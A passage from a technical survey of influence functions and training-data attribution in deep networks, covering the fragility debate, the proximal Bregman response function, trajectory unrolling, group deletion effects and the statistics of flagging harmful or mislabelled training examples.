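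They also tested the score by removing training images and retraining a ResNet-34 network, on five versions of image datasets with real labelling errors. Training on all the images gave an average test accuracy of 80.90%. Removing the 5% of images with the most harmful inner-product scores raised it to 82.27%, compared with 82.05% for influence functions computed with LiSSA, which took more than 100 times as long to run. Averaging the inner product over five randomly perturbed copies of the network raised accuracy to 82.93%.

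TracIn, which sums the product over training checkpoints, reached only 80.07%, below the result with no removal. Its success on CIFAR-10 came from self-influence scores, where each checkpoint adds the squared length of a gradient, which is never negative. This test used scores for a validation set, where contributions from different checkpoints can have opposite signs and cancel.

The same comparison included a self-influence version of the inner product, which uses no validation images and removes the training images with the largest gradients. It averaged 82.45%, slightly more than the single inner product with the validation set. Much of the gain on these datasets may therefore come from discarding images the network fits badly, whether or not they harm any particular held-out prediction.

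## What influence functions estimate in deep networks, 2019 to 2026

Koh and Liang had compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on one small convolutional network, and the two agreed fairly well. From 2020, other groups repeated the check on larger networks and often found little agreement. This is partly because, in a deep network, the formula estimates something other than the effect of deleting an example and retraining.

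### Assumptions that a deep network breaks

The influence function requires a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but deep networks have many directions where the loss is flat. For example, if a network computes u·v·x from an input x, doubling u and halving v leaves every prediction unchanged, so the Hessian at a minimum has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse.

In other directions the loss curves downwards. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, report a curvature of about −5 in a ResNet image network whose weight penalty was around 0.0001. Damping would have to exceed 5 to make the network's Hessian positive definite, and that much would far outweigh the curvature in every direction where the loss curves only gently.

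Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. If they delete an example and resume training, part of the change in the network comes from the extra training. Training starts from random weights and visits examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, and there is no single "network without example j". A new run may also learn different features. An influence function that covers every layer accounts for small changes in the features near the current weights, but not for a run that ends far from those weights.

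Schioppa and colleagues proved that the influence formula can be justified without convexity. If the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point, a slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, and the influence formula gives the direction towards it. If the Hessian is singular, the same holds once the weights are fixed along the flat directions. But neither result guarantees that retraining would reach that nearby point.

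### The dispute over fragility

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with retraining on networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because networks trained on it are small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They chose the test flower with the highest loss, deleted influential training flowers one at a time, and trained for another 7,500 steps from the existing weights. They used Spearman correlation to compare the rankings of the estimated and actual changes in loss.

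For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it. An approximate solver did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian, so the solver was not the main problem.

The experiments on larger networks used one test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. The networks were retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

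| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The correlation clearly falls from the smallest network to the largest, but the smaller differences may be noise, because a correlation over 40 deletions has a standard error of about 0.16 when there is no true relationship. Weight decay didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 trained without weight decay reached a correlation of 0.73 for the highest-loss image.

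On a small digit network like Koh and Liang's, the estimates were good for the 100 most influential training images but much worse for 100 images around the 30th percentile of influence. So a ranking can be reliable near the top but close to arbitrary further down.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images between influence estimates and the results of deletion tests were all below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then trained the original network on all the images for two more epochs, the same amount of extra training as in the deletion tests. The loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, even with nothing deleted. The deletion tests therefore measured the effect of extra training at least as much as the effect of deletion, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the estimates' accuracy.

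Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They pointed out that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. But their version, unlike the original, computed influence for the last layer only and retrained only that layer after each deletion. Depth is less likely to affect the correlation in such a test because the earlier layers stay fixed.

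Epifano and colleagues also saw the correlation fall sharply in larger networks. They blamed the way the estimates were checked, because the test loss jumped about during retraining on handwritten digits, as if the network had left its original minimum. They also showed that a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 can occur both when the estimated and actual changes match after rescaling and when they differ widely. This second objection matters more for deciding whether to delete an example, which requires the sign and some idea of the size of the change, than for deciding which examples to inspect first, which requires only their order.

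### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between full retraining and the influence estimate into five parts. They started with full retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the estimate.

| Part of the mismatch | The two things it compares |
|---|---|
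| Warm-start gap | Retraining from the initial weights, and continuing from the trained ones |
| Proximity gap | Continuing freely, and continuing with a penalty for moving away from the trained weights |
| Non-convergence gap | Continuing to fit the training labels, and holding on to the network's current predictions |
| Linearisation error | Solving the resulting problem in full, and solving it to first order |
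| Solver error | Solving the first-order problem exactly, and using an approximate solver |

The proximity penalty is the damping that practitioners add to the Hessian. Bae and colleagues call only the last two parts errors, because the other three come from estimating a different quantity. They measured all five parts on tasks including regression, image classification and language modelling. For most networks, the two errors were at most a tenth the size of the other three parts.

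Influence functions therefore closely approximate what Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF describes how the trained weights would change if further training raised the loss on example j while keeping the weights and the predictions on the training set close to their current values.

Let w_s be the trained weights, which need not be at a minimum, and let f_i(w) be the network's output on training example i. The PBRF is the w that minimises

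(1/n) Σ_i D_i(f_i(w), f_i(w_s)) − εL_j(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w_s‖²,

where γ is the damping strength and ε = 1/n corresponds to deletion. The Bregman divergence D_i measures how far an output a has moved from the current output b:

D_i(a, b) = ℓ_i(a) − ℓ_i(b) − ℓ_i′(b)(a − b),

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i as a function of the output. For halved squared error, this reduces to ½(a − b)², so the network's own predictions replace the training labels. With no deletion (ε = 0), the minimum is at w_s itself. The current weights are therefore optimal for this objective even if training stopped early.

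Bae and colleagues obtain the influence estimate by approximating each output as linear in the weights and the loss as quadratic in the outputs. This replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs but drops the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights. The Gauss–Newton Hessian has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

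The running example shows how the PBRF differs from retraining. Suppose training stops at w = 0.2, before it reaches the minimum at 1/3, and let the ridge penalty λ = 1 set the strength of the proximity term. The readout then predicts 0.4 for the held-out pair (2, 2). After multiplying by n, the PBRF for deleting the mislabelled pair (3, 0) minimises

½·15(w − 0.2)² − ½(3w)²,

which gives w = 0.5 and a prediction of 1.0, a rise of 0.6. Retraining to the minimum without the pair gives a prediction of 1.67, a rise of 1.27. Of this rise, 0.27 comes from finishing the training and 1.0 from the deletion. The influence function, which linearises the PBRF, estimates a rise of only 0.24, because it ignores the pair's leverage of 0.6.

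The next table gives Pearson correlations of influence estimates with retraining and with the PBRF for networks trained on handwritten digits. The correlations are for the change in test loss when Bae and colleagues deleted randomly chosen training images one at a time.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Continuing from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
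| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The rankings agreed less closely in some cases, with Spearman correlations with the PBRF of 0.52 for LeNet and 0.76 for ResNet-20. Deleting a random image also tends to have a small effect, which noise can easily hide, so this comparison puts retraining at a greater disadvantage than one limited to influential images.

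Bae and colleagues also varied the network and the training. Wider networks had less linearisation error, longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced all five parts of the discrepancy with retraining. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so the estimate was more accurate for a quantity that was itself further from the result of retraining. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong effect of depth.

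Later work has largely adopted this account. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the PBRF as its target for language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a classical response to the original formula's poor performance. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton estimate as the exact influence for the PBRF. That estimate is exact for the rate of change, but it can fall far short of the full PBRF when leverage is high, as the example above shows.

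Bae and colleagues suggest using the PBRF instead of retraining for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. That is reasonable for deciding which examples to inspect. But a negative PBRF effect on held-out loss doesn't establish that an example is harmful as defined here, because harm depends on what happens when the example is deleted and the model is refitted.

### Unrolling the training run

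Instead of starting from the final weights, unrolling follows the effect of one example through every training step. Reduce the weight of example j by a small amount ε, and let ρ_t be the rate at which the weights at step t change with ε. Differentiating the gradient step gives

ρ_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t)ρ_t + (η_t/B)∇L_j(w_t),

where η_t is the learning rate, B is the batch size, and H_t is the Hessian of the batch loss. The last term appears only at steps where j is in the batch. The other term carries earlier changes forward, shrinking them where the loss curves upwards and enlarging them where it curves downwards. According to Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Satoshi Hara, Atsushi Nitanda and Takanori Maehara introduced this kind of estimate in 2019 under the name SGD-influence.

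In the running example, gradient descent starts from w = 0 and takes steps of size 0.02 on the whole summed loss. Each step multiplies the old response by 1 − 0.02 × 15 = 0.7 and adds 0.02 times the gradient for the mislabelled pair. That gradient is zero at first, because a readout with zero weight predicts 0, which matches the pair's wrong label. The estimated effect of deleting the pair on the held-out prediction is 0.19 after 5 steps and 0.34 after 10. With more steps it approaches 0.40, the influence function's estimate at the minimum.

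Schioppa and colleagues pointed out that TracIn leaves out the term that carries earlier changes forward. It counts each step's effect as permanent, although later steps on other examples undo part of it. In this example, summing the individual contributions without that term gives 0.81 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 100, even though training settled long before step 100.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proved that unrolling also approaches the influence function in deep networks, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that stochastic gradient descent, with a suitably decreasing learning rate, converges to a local minimum, which needn't be unique. The influence function is computed with a pseudoinverse that ignores the flat directions, and the component in those directions depends on the history of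 the run. At a saddle point, the unrolled response diverges.

In a regression on the strength of concrete, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The gradient of the measured prediction lay almost entirely outside the flat directions, so the history-dependent part made little difference. The theorem requires long training and fairly fast convergence, and a network whose training stops early may be far from the limit.

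### Why influence fades

Unrolling also explains why small changes can become unpredictable. With a learning rate of 0.01, a curvature of +5 multiplies a change by 0.95 at every step, leaving less than 1% of it after 100 steps, while a curvature of −5 multiplies it by 1.05, making it about 130 times larger after the same number of steps. Once a change is large, a first-order estimate made at the original weights no longer describes it.

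Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between the original and reweighted runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. In their experiments, the distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Both experiments kept the same batch order and random seeds across runs, so the growth came from the training dynamics alone.

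They then reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and compared the predicted and actual loss changes on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined steadily. They concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning on changed data, but not the effect of retraining from scratch.

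A short horizon can still be enough to correct a mistake. For each misclassified test example, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction and relabelled them with the test example's correct label. They then fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps with these examples included. On film reviews, this corrected far more mistakes than relabelling random training examples from the same class. Extra training on the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction, with their labels unchanged, also corrected far more mistakes than the random relabelling.

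On CIFAR-10, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2% on average over the random choice and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Training on the opposing examples did not work, because only 54% of them had the label that the test image needed.

These tests show that influence scores can find examples with some control over a particular prediction, but not that the original examples were faulty. Many of the relabelled examples may have been correct, and giving them wrong labels corrects one prediction but may worsen others. Schioppa and colleagues tracked whether predictions on 50 other test examples stayed the same, but left the trade-off between correcting some predictions and preserving others for later work.

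### Predicting a distribution of outcomes

Schioppa and colleagues tried to predict how an individual training run would change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that it is better to predict changes in the whole distribution of networks that random training can produce. In their distributional attribution, an example's influence is the difference in the distribution of a held-out measurement, such as a loss or a prediction, between runs with the example and runs without it. An analyst can compare the two distributions' means, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other.

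Deleting a training example can affect the mean prediction and the variation between training runs differently. In a small regression task, deleting one point shifted the mean prediction most, while deleting another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find images whose removal would reduce the variance of a measurement, and retraining without them did reduce it. An example can therefore affect reliability even if it hardly changes the average loss.

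They estimate the distribution of networks trained without example j by training several networks on the full data and adding each network's own influence estimate, (1/n)H⁻¹∇L_j, to its weights, which avoids retraining. Any one of the shifted networks may be far from the network that a particular retraining run would produce, but the collection still has about the right mean and spread.

This view also changes how we should interpret the failed retraining tests. If deleting an example shifts the mean held-out loss by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, measuring that shift with a standard error of half its size takes about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Even a perfect estimate of the mean shift would then correlate poorly with results from a handful of retrained networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than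 broken.

Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem. In a later version of the paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain that removing one example can shift every later example to a different batch, and that a tiny change can send training towards a different solution. They report that influence functions worked better on downstream tasks when they treated the scores as predictions about a distribution rather than about a run with a fixed seed.

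### Errors in following a trajectory

Unrolling follows a specific training run, so its formula has to match the optimiser. Deng and colleagues found that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, while most modern networks use AdamW, which scales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Deleting an example changes those averages as well as the current step. Their method, AdamW-influence, therefore tracks changes in the weights and both averages through later steps.

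They tested it by leaving one example out of a single update, repeating the rest of the run, and measuring the change in validation loss. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the estimated and actual changes at the highest and lowest learning rates tested.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain gradient descent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, digits | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
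| Perceptron, digits | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Using the formula for the correct optimiser improved the estimates in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more. For the convolutional network at a learning rate of 0.001, the AdamW formula was six times better but still close to useless. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. This error grows with larger steps and accumulates over longer runs. For examples used near the end of training, the estimated ranking within a batch was almost perfect at all three learning rates tested on digits.

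Deng and colleagues also derived an error estimate that needs no retraining. Its rank correlation with the actual error in the weights was between 0.83 and 0.89, so an analyst could use it to set aside the least reliable scores.

They then used the scores to choose training examples during a run, judging each candidate by its predicted effect on validation loss K steps later. A longer horizon captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. For a perceptron on digits, the best K tested was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. In four settings, choosing examples this way with a short horizon matched or beat scoring them over a whole completed run. This fits Schioppa and colleagues' finding that influence estimates are most useful over short stretches of training.

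### Absence needs a stated training procedure

An example can be removed from a single update or from training altogether, so Li and colleagues include the training process in what they call a counterfactual specification. If training is random, the influence is the average change in behaviour over the new models that training could produce.

The exact effect of the mislabelled pair in the running example is different under each training procedure below. Every gradient step uses the whole dataset and a learning rate of 0.02.

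| How the readout trains without the pair | Compared with | Change in held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Refit to the minimum | The minimum with all pairs | +1.00 |
| Ten further steps from the full-data minimum | That minimum | +0.72 |
| Ten steps from zero weight | Ten steps from zero weight with all pairs | +0.55 |
| Ten steps from zero weight, leaving the pair out of the last step only | Ten steps from zero weight with all pairs | +0.12 |

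None of these numbers contains an approximation error. A method that estimates +0.12 accurately would look badly wrong if someone checked it against the full refit.

The ranking of examples can change as well as the sizes of their estimated influences. Li and colleagues tested this with the regularised logistic regression on clothing images described earlier. Rankings based on one and five gradient steps were similar, but the ranking from the inverse Hessian, which describes complete re-optimisation after a tiny change in an example's weight, was almost unrelated to the one-step ranking. Non-convexity cannot explain this difference, because the regression has a single minimum. A single step follows the example's own gradient, while re-optimisation also includes the response of all the other examples.

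For a linear readout on frozen features, even plain feature similarity, φ_vᵀφ_j, exactly measures the effect of a training step. It is the change in the prediction on v, per unit of step size, after one gradient step that raises the prediction on j regardless of its label. Because the score doesn't depend on whether j's label is right, it can't identify a harmful example on its own.

### What changes when the features are frozen

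A ridge readout on frozen features avoids most of the problems above, because its loss has a single minimum and no flat or negative curvature. A direct solver can find that minimum, so there is no need to stop early. If the proximity term has the same strength as the ridge penalty, the PBRF at the minimum is exactly the deletion effect. The linearisation error is then only the missing factor of 1/(1 − h_j), which the exact formula includes.

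Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, the unrolled response has no component in the flat directions. Unrolling therefore converges to the influence function alone.

The features still come from one random training run. Another run on the same data could produce different features, and therefore a different deletion effect for the same pair of examples. An analyst can check this by training several networks, computing the exact effects for each, and looking for training examples that appear harmful in most of them. This measures how much the result depends on the run, but finding out whether deleting an example would help the full network requires retraining the earlier layers without it.

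## Removing groups of examples and testing for harm, 2019 to 2026

Cleaning a training set means removing many examples together, but the scores described so far estimate the effect of removing one. The effect of removing a group does not equal the sum of its members' individual effects, even in ridge regression, where each individual score can be exact. First-order influence functions nevertheless estimate the group's effect by adding the estimates for its members.

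### Deleting a group from a ridge readout

Let G be a group of training examples, r_G the vector of their residuals, and M_vG the row of their cross-leverages with held-out example v. Let H_GG be the group's block of the hat matrix, with each member's leverage on the diagonal and the cross-leverages between members, φ_iᵀA⁻¹φ_j, everywhere else. Deleting the whole group and refitting with the same λ changes the prediction on v by

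−M_vG (I − H_GG)⁻¹ r_G.

The relabelling argument for a single example also proves this formula. Let e_G be the errors that a readout fitted without the group makes on the group's labels. As before, deleting the group has the same effect as lowering its labels by e_G. This moves the group's fitted values to ŷ_G − H_GG e_G, which must equal y_G − e_G. So (I − H_GG)e_G = r_G, and the prediction on v changes by −M_vG e_G. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for least squares.

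When the group's members have no cross-leverage with one another, H_GG is diagonal and the formula reduces to the sum of the single-deletion effects. Otherwise, the off-diagonal entries make that sum wrong.

Suppose the running example contains the mislabelled pair (3, 0) twice. Then A = 24, w = 5/24, and the readout predicts 0.417 for the held-out pair (2, 2). Each copy has leverage 0.375, cross-leverage 0.25 with the held-out pair, and residual −0.625. Deleting one copy raises the prediction by 0.25 × 0.625/(1 − 0.375) = 0.25. When both copies are deleted, the off-diagonal entries of H_GG are also 0.375, so each entry of e_G is −0.625/(1 − 0.75) = −2.5. The prediction then rises by 2 × 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.25, five times the effect of deleting one copy.

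Before the duplication, deleting the mislabelled pair raised the prediction by 1.0. Adding a second copy cuts the score to a quarter, even though it doubles the amount of error in the data. With ten copies, deleting one raises the prediction by only 0.011, while deleting all ten raises it by 1.56. An analyst who inspects only high-scoring examples can therefore miss an error because it is common. Ranking by training loss does even worse on the data with two copies. The correct pairs have residuals of 0.79 and 1.58, which are larger than those of the two wrong copies, so the wrong copies rank last.

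Hu and colleagues show that if c identical examples each have leverage h, deleting all of them has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one. This ratio always exceeds c, and it grows without limit as ch approaches 1.

### Sums of influence on real data

Koh and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They trained regularised logistic models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of training examples for each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training set. Some groups were random. To try to make the approximation fail, they also built groups of examples with similar features, similar gradients or a large influence on the same test example. They then retrained the model without each group.

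The summed influences were often much smaller than the actual effects, but they ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues could not fully explain this agreement, which their theory does not guarantee. On synthetic data, they found groups for which the summed influence had the opposite sign to a Newton-step estimate of the true effect.

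Rubinstein and Hopkins later offered an explanation for why the sums can rank groups correctly while understating their effects. If most examples have similar leverage, the missing factor 1/(1 − h_j) is about the same for all of them, so the sums understate every group's effect to a similar degree. But in their test with 9,600 cat and dog images and 2,048 frozen features, groups chosen in different ways had different ratios of true to estimated effect, and the sums ranked them incorrectly. Adding up leverage-corrected scores instead gave accurate results.

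That corrected sum still omits the cross-leverages between examples in the group. Rubinstein and Hopkins's error bound relies on these being small, which is reasonable for unrelated examples in many dimensions but not for near-copies. For the two copies of (3, 0), the corrected sum is 0.5, but the true effect is 1.25.

Koh and colleagues also studied groups that arise naturally. In one dataset, automatic rules labelled texts according to whether they described a chemical causing a disease. A rule's influence on test loss depended on how many texts it labelled and hardly at all on how often it was right. Part of the reason is that each rule gives only one of the two labels, so removing a rule that labels many texts shifts the balance between the classes. In a second dataset, crowdworkers were given sentences from five genres and wrote follow-on sentences that agreed with them, contradicted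 them or were neutral. How much a worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence, and workers whose examples improved predictions in some genres made them worse in others.

### Two kinds of correction

The exact formula suggests a way to improve the sum. The inverse expands into a series,

(I − H_GG)⁻¹ = I + H_GG + H_GG² + …,

and the summed influence keeps only the first term. For the two copies of (3, 0), one term gives 0.31, two give 0.55 and three give 0.72, on the way to 1.25. The series converges slowly here because the copies have a combined leverage of 0.75.

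Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived the second-order term for general losses. For a group of g examples out of n, this term scales with (g/n)², so it is negligible for one example but not for a large group. When they removed half of the training images from a logistic digit classifier, adding the term improved the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by more than 55%. In deep networks, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimates were good.

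Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct a different error, which comes from the curvature of the held-out loss. Suppose that two deletions change a prediction by δ₁ and δ₂, and that these changes do add up. The squared loss then changes by

−2r_v(δ₁ + δ₂) + (δ₁ + δ₂)²,

which contains a term 2δ₁δ₂ that belongs to neither deletion alone. If the current error is 1 and each deletion raises the prediction by 0.9, either one cuts the squared loss from 1 to 0.01, but both together overshoot and leave a loss of 0.64. So two examples can each be harmful although the best choice is to remove only one of them.

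Heo and colleagues add this interaction to the summed influence and keep the first-order estimate of how the weights move. They tested the method on groups of similar examples in six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small ResNet. It had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six, exceeding the plain sum's by up to 0.67. The second-order term from Basu, You and Feizi was unstable in the same tests.

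On the data with two copies of (3, 0), the loss correction moves the estimate further from the true value. Deleting both copies lowers the squared loss by 2.40. The summed influence predicts a fall of 0.99, and the correction shrinks this to 0.89. The correction relies on the estimated change in the prediction being about right, but here the estimate is only a quarter of the true change. For a ridge readout, an analyst can avoid both approximations by computing the group's exact effect on each prediction and then the resulting loss.

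### Why greedy removal fails

The group formula evaluates a group that someone has already chosen. Finding the group with the largest effect is much harder. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) describes a microcredit trial with more than 16,500 households. Broderick and colleagues had already shown that dropping 15 of them reverses the sign of the result and makes the reversed result statistically significant. Checking every set of 16 households at one second each would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

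The usual shortcut scores every example once and removes those with the highest scores. Hu and colleagues proved that this can select the wrong group even in linear regression with exact scores for single examples, and they named two causes. In amplification, as in the duplicated data, a group's effect exceeds the sum of its members' effects. In cancellation, adding an example to the group reduces the group's effect, even though removing that example alone would have moved the prediction in the desired direction.

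A small case shows cancellation. Two training examples have features (1, 1) and label 1, a third has features (1, −2) and label −10, and λ = 1. The readout predicts −2 for a held-out input with features (1, 0). Deleting the third example raises the prediction by 2.40, and deleting one of the first two raises it by 0.06, but deleting the third and one of the first two together raises it by only 2.33. The third example pulls the fit above the labels of the first two, so deleting one of them raises the prediction. Once the third is gone, deleting one of them lowers it.

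Recomputing the scores after each removal fixes this. Once the third example is removed, the refitted readout gives the other two negative scores, and the procedure stops. Hu and colleagues proved that recomputing finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if the most influential single example belongs to that pair. They also compared the two procedures on concrete strength, waveform classification and handwritten digits, using a small neural network for the digits. Recomputing selected groups with more influence at every group size tested.

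The procedure can still miss a better group at its first step because of amplification. Take the data with two copies of (3, 0) and add a fifth pair, (1, −2). The prediction on the held-out pair (2, 2) is now 0.24. Deleting (1, −2) raises it by 0.18 and deleting one copy of (3, 0) raises it by 0.14, so the procedure deletes (1, −2) first. Its best second step is to delete one copy of (3, 0), for a total rise of 0.43. Deleting both copies instead would have raised the prediction by 0.62, but the procedure never revisits its first choice. If a third removal were allowed, it would delete the second copy too, so the mistake matters most when few removals are allowed.

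Huang and colleagues asked an easier question, whether a method can find a set containing less than 1% of the data whose removal reverses the sign of a regression coefficient. Recomputing after each removal was the only method that passed all their tests on synthetic and real data, and it ran orders of magnitude faster than some alternatives. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' result, because a set can reverse a conclusion without being the most influential set of its size. In 1980, Belsley, Kuh and Welsch had already suggested removing outliers one at a time, because one outlier can mask another.

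### How certain a harm score is

An exact deletion formula calculates how removing training examples changes predictions on the available held-out examples. People clean a dataset to improve predictions on future examples, and the validation set is only a sample of those.

The average of training example j's column of deletion effects over m validation examples has a standard error of s_j/√m, where s_j is the standard deviation of the entries in the column. If deleting an example changes the loss on 1,000 validation examples by −0.003 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.0016 and the average lies 1.9 standard errors below zero. For one example chosen in advance, this would be fair evidence of harm.

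A score more than two standard errors on the harmful side is weak evidence against an example picked out of thousands. Under a normal approximation, an example with no true effect has a 2.3% chance of scoring that high, so about 230 out of 10,000 such examples would pass the threshold. If the data also contained 100 truly harmful examples and all of them passed, fewer than a third of the flagged examples would be harmful. Raising the threshold to 3.7 standard errors would cut the expected number of false alarms to about one, but it would also miss examples that do slight harm.

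The figure of 230 is an average, and a particular validation set can produce many more or fewer. All the columns use the same held-out examples, so an unusual sample shifts many scores together. The standard error is also too small if the validation set contains near-copies, such as neighbouring frames of a video, because they aren't independent.

Selection also inflates the scores of the examples that pass. Examples with no true effect that clear the two-standard-error threshold have an average score of about 2.4 standard errors. Deleting them therefore seems to help on the validation set used to choose them, and refitting without them may well show an improvement on that set, but their expected benefit on a fresh set is zero. An analyst must judge the chosen examples on held-out data not used to choose them. If the analyst then uses this second set to decide how many examples to remove,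 or to compare scoring methods, it becomes part of the selection and a third set is needed. Separate held-out data matters even more when scores are recomputed after each removal, since every step is another choice fitted to the same validation set.

Randomness in training causes a similar selection error. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated influence by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing the networks that had seen a given training image with those that had not. They ran this procedure twice on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 2,000 networks each time. They kept pairs of training and test images in which the training image raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each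 list also appeared in the other. With the cutoff near 10 points, the lists agreed much less, mainly because of selection bias.

### Harmful, mislabelled and rare examples

A wrong label doesn't by itself make an example harmful. If we add (3, 6), whose correct label is also 3, to the running example's original three pairs, the readout predicts 1.92 for the held-out pair. This is close to the true value of 2 because the two wrong labels offset each other. Deleting (3, 6) lowers the prediction to 0.67 and deleting (3, 0) raises it to 3.07, so both mislabelled examples are helpful. Correcting both labels to 3 would not change the readout.

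Rare examples cause the opposite confusion, because they can look like errors while being useful. Feldman and Zhang gave each training image a memorisation score, which measures the image's influence on its own classification. The score is how much more likely a network is to label the image correctly when the image is in the training set. A high score means that the rest of the data does not predict the label. The images with high scores were a mixture of atypical images, ambiguous images and labelling errors.

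About 32% of the training images in ImageNet had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Although these included the mislabelled images, removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. A random selection consists mostly of easy images that others can replace.

Feldman had proposed an explanation in earlier theoretical work. Real data contain many rare kinds of example, and the training set may include only one of a given kind. Memorising that example's label helps the model predict future examples of that kind, but nothing in the training set distinguishes the example from a mislabelled outlier. A model that does well on rare kinds therefore has to memorise some useless labels too.

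Results on CIFAR-100 support this account. Feldman and Zhang removed every training image that belonged to a selected pair, and average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in those pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Most of these test images depended strongly on a single training image.

A validation set can miss this kind of benefit. If a rare kind makes up one in 5,000 examples, a validation set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none. The training example's benefit is then not measured, but any slight damage it does to common predictions is, so it may appear harmful. A larger validation set, or one with extra examples of known rare kinds, reduces this risk.

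*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation by accuracy at predicting random labels, and reports no correlation between this measure and Feldman and Zhang's scores. It concludes that less memorisation and better generalisation are not directly linked. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) gives a further reason to keep rare examples, arguing that memorising them can also help a model with new combinations of familiar features.

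To save computation, Feldman and Zhang trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features, and refitted only the final layer on random subsets. With this method, only 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The network had already placed the memorised images near others of their class, so the final layer could classify them without being fitted to their labels. Deleting a rare example when refitting only the final layer may therefore look harmless, even if removing it before training the whole network would have reduced accuracy.

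### Finding wrong labels in 2025 and 2026

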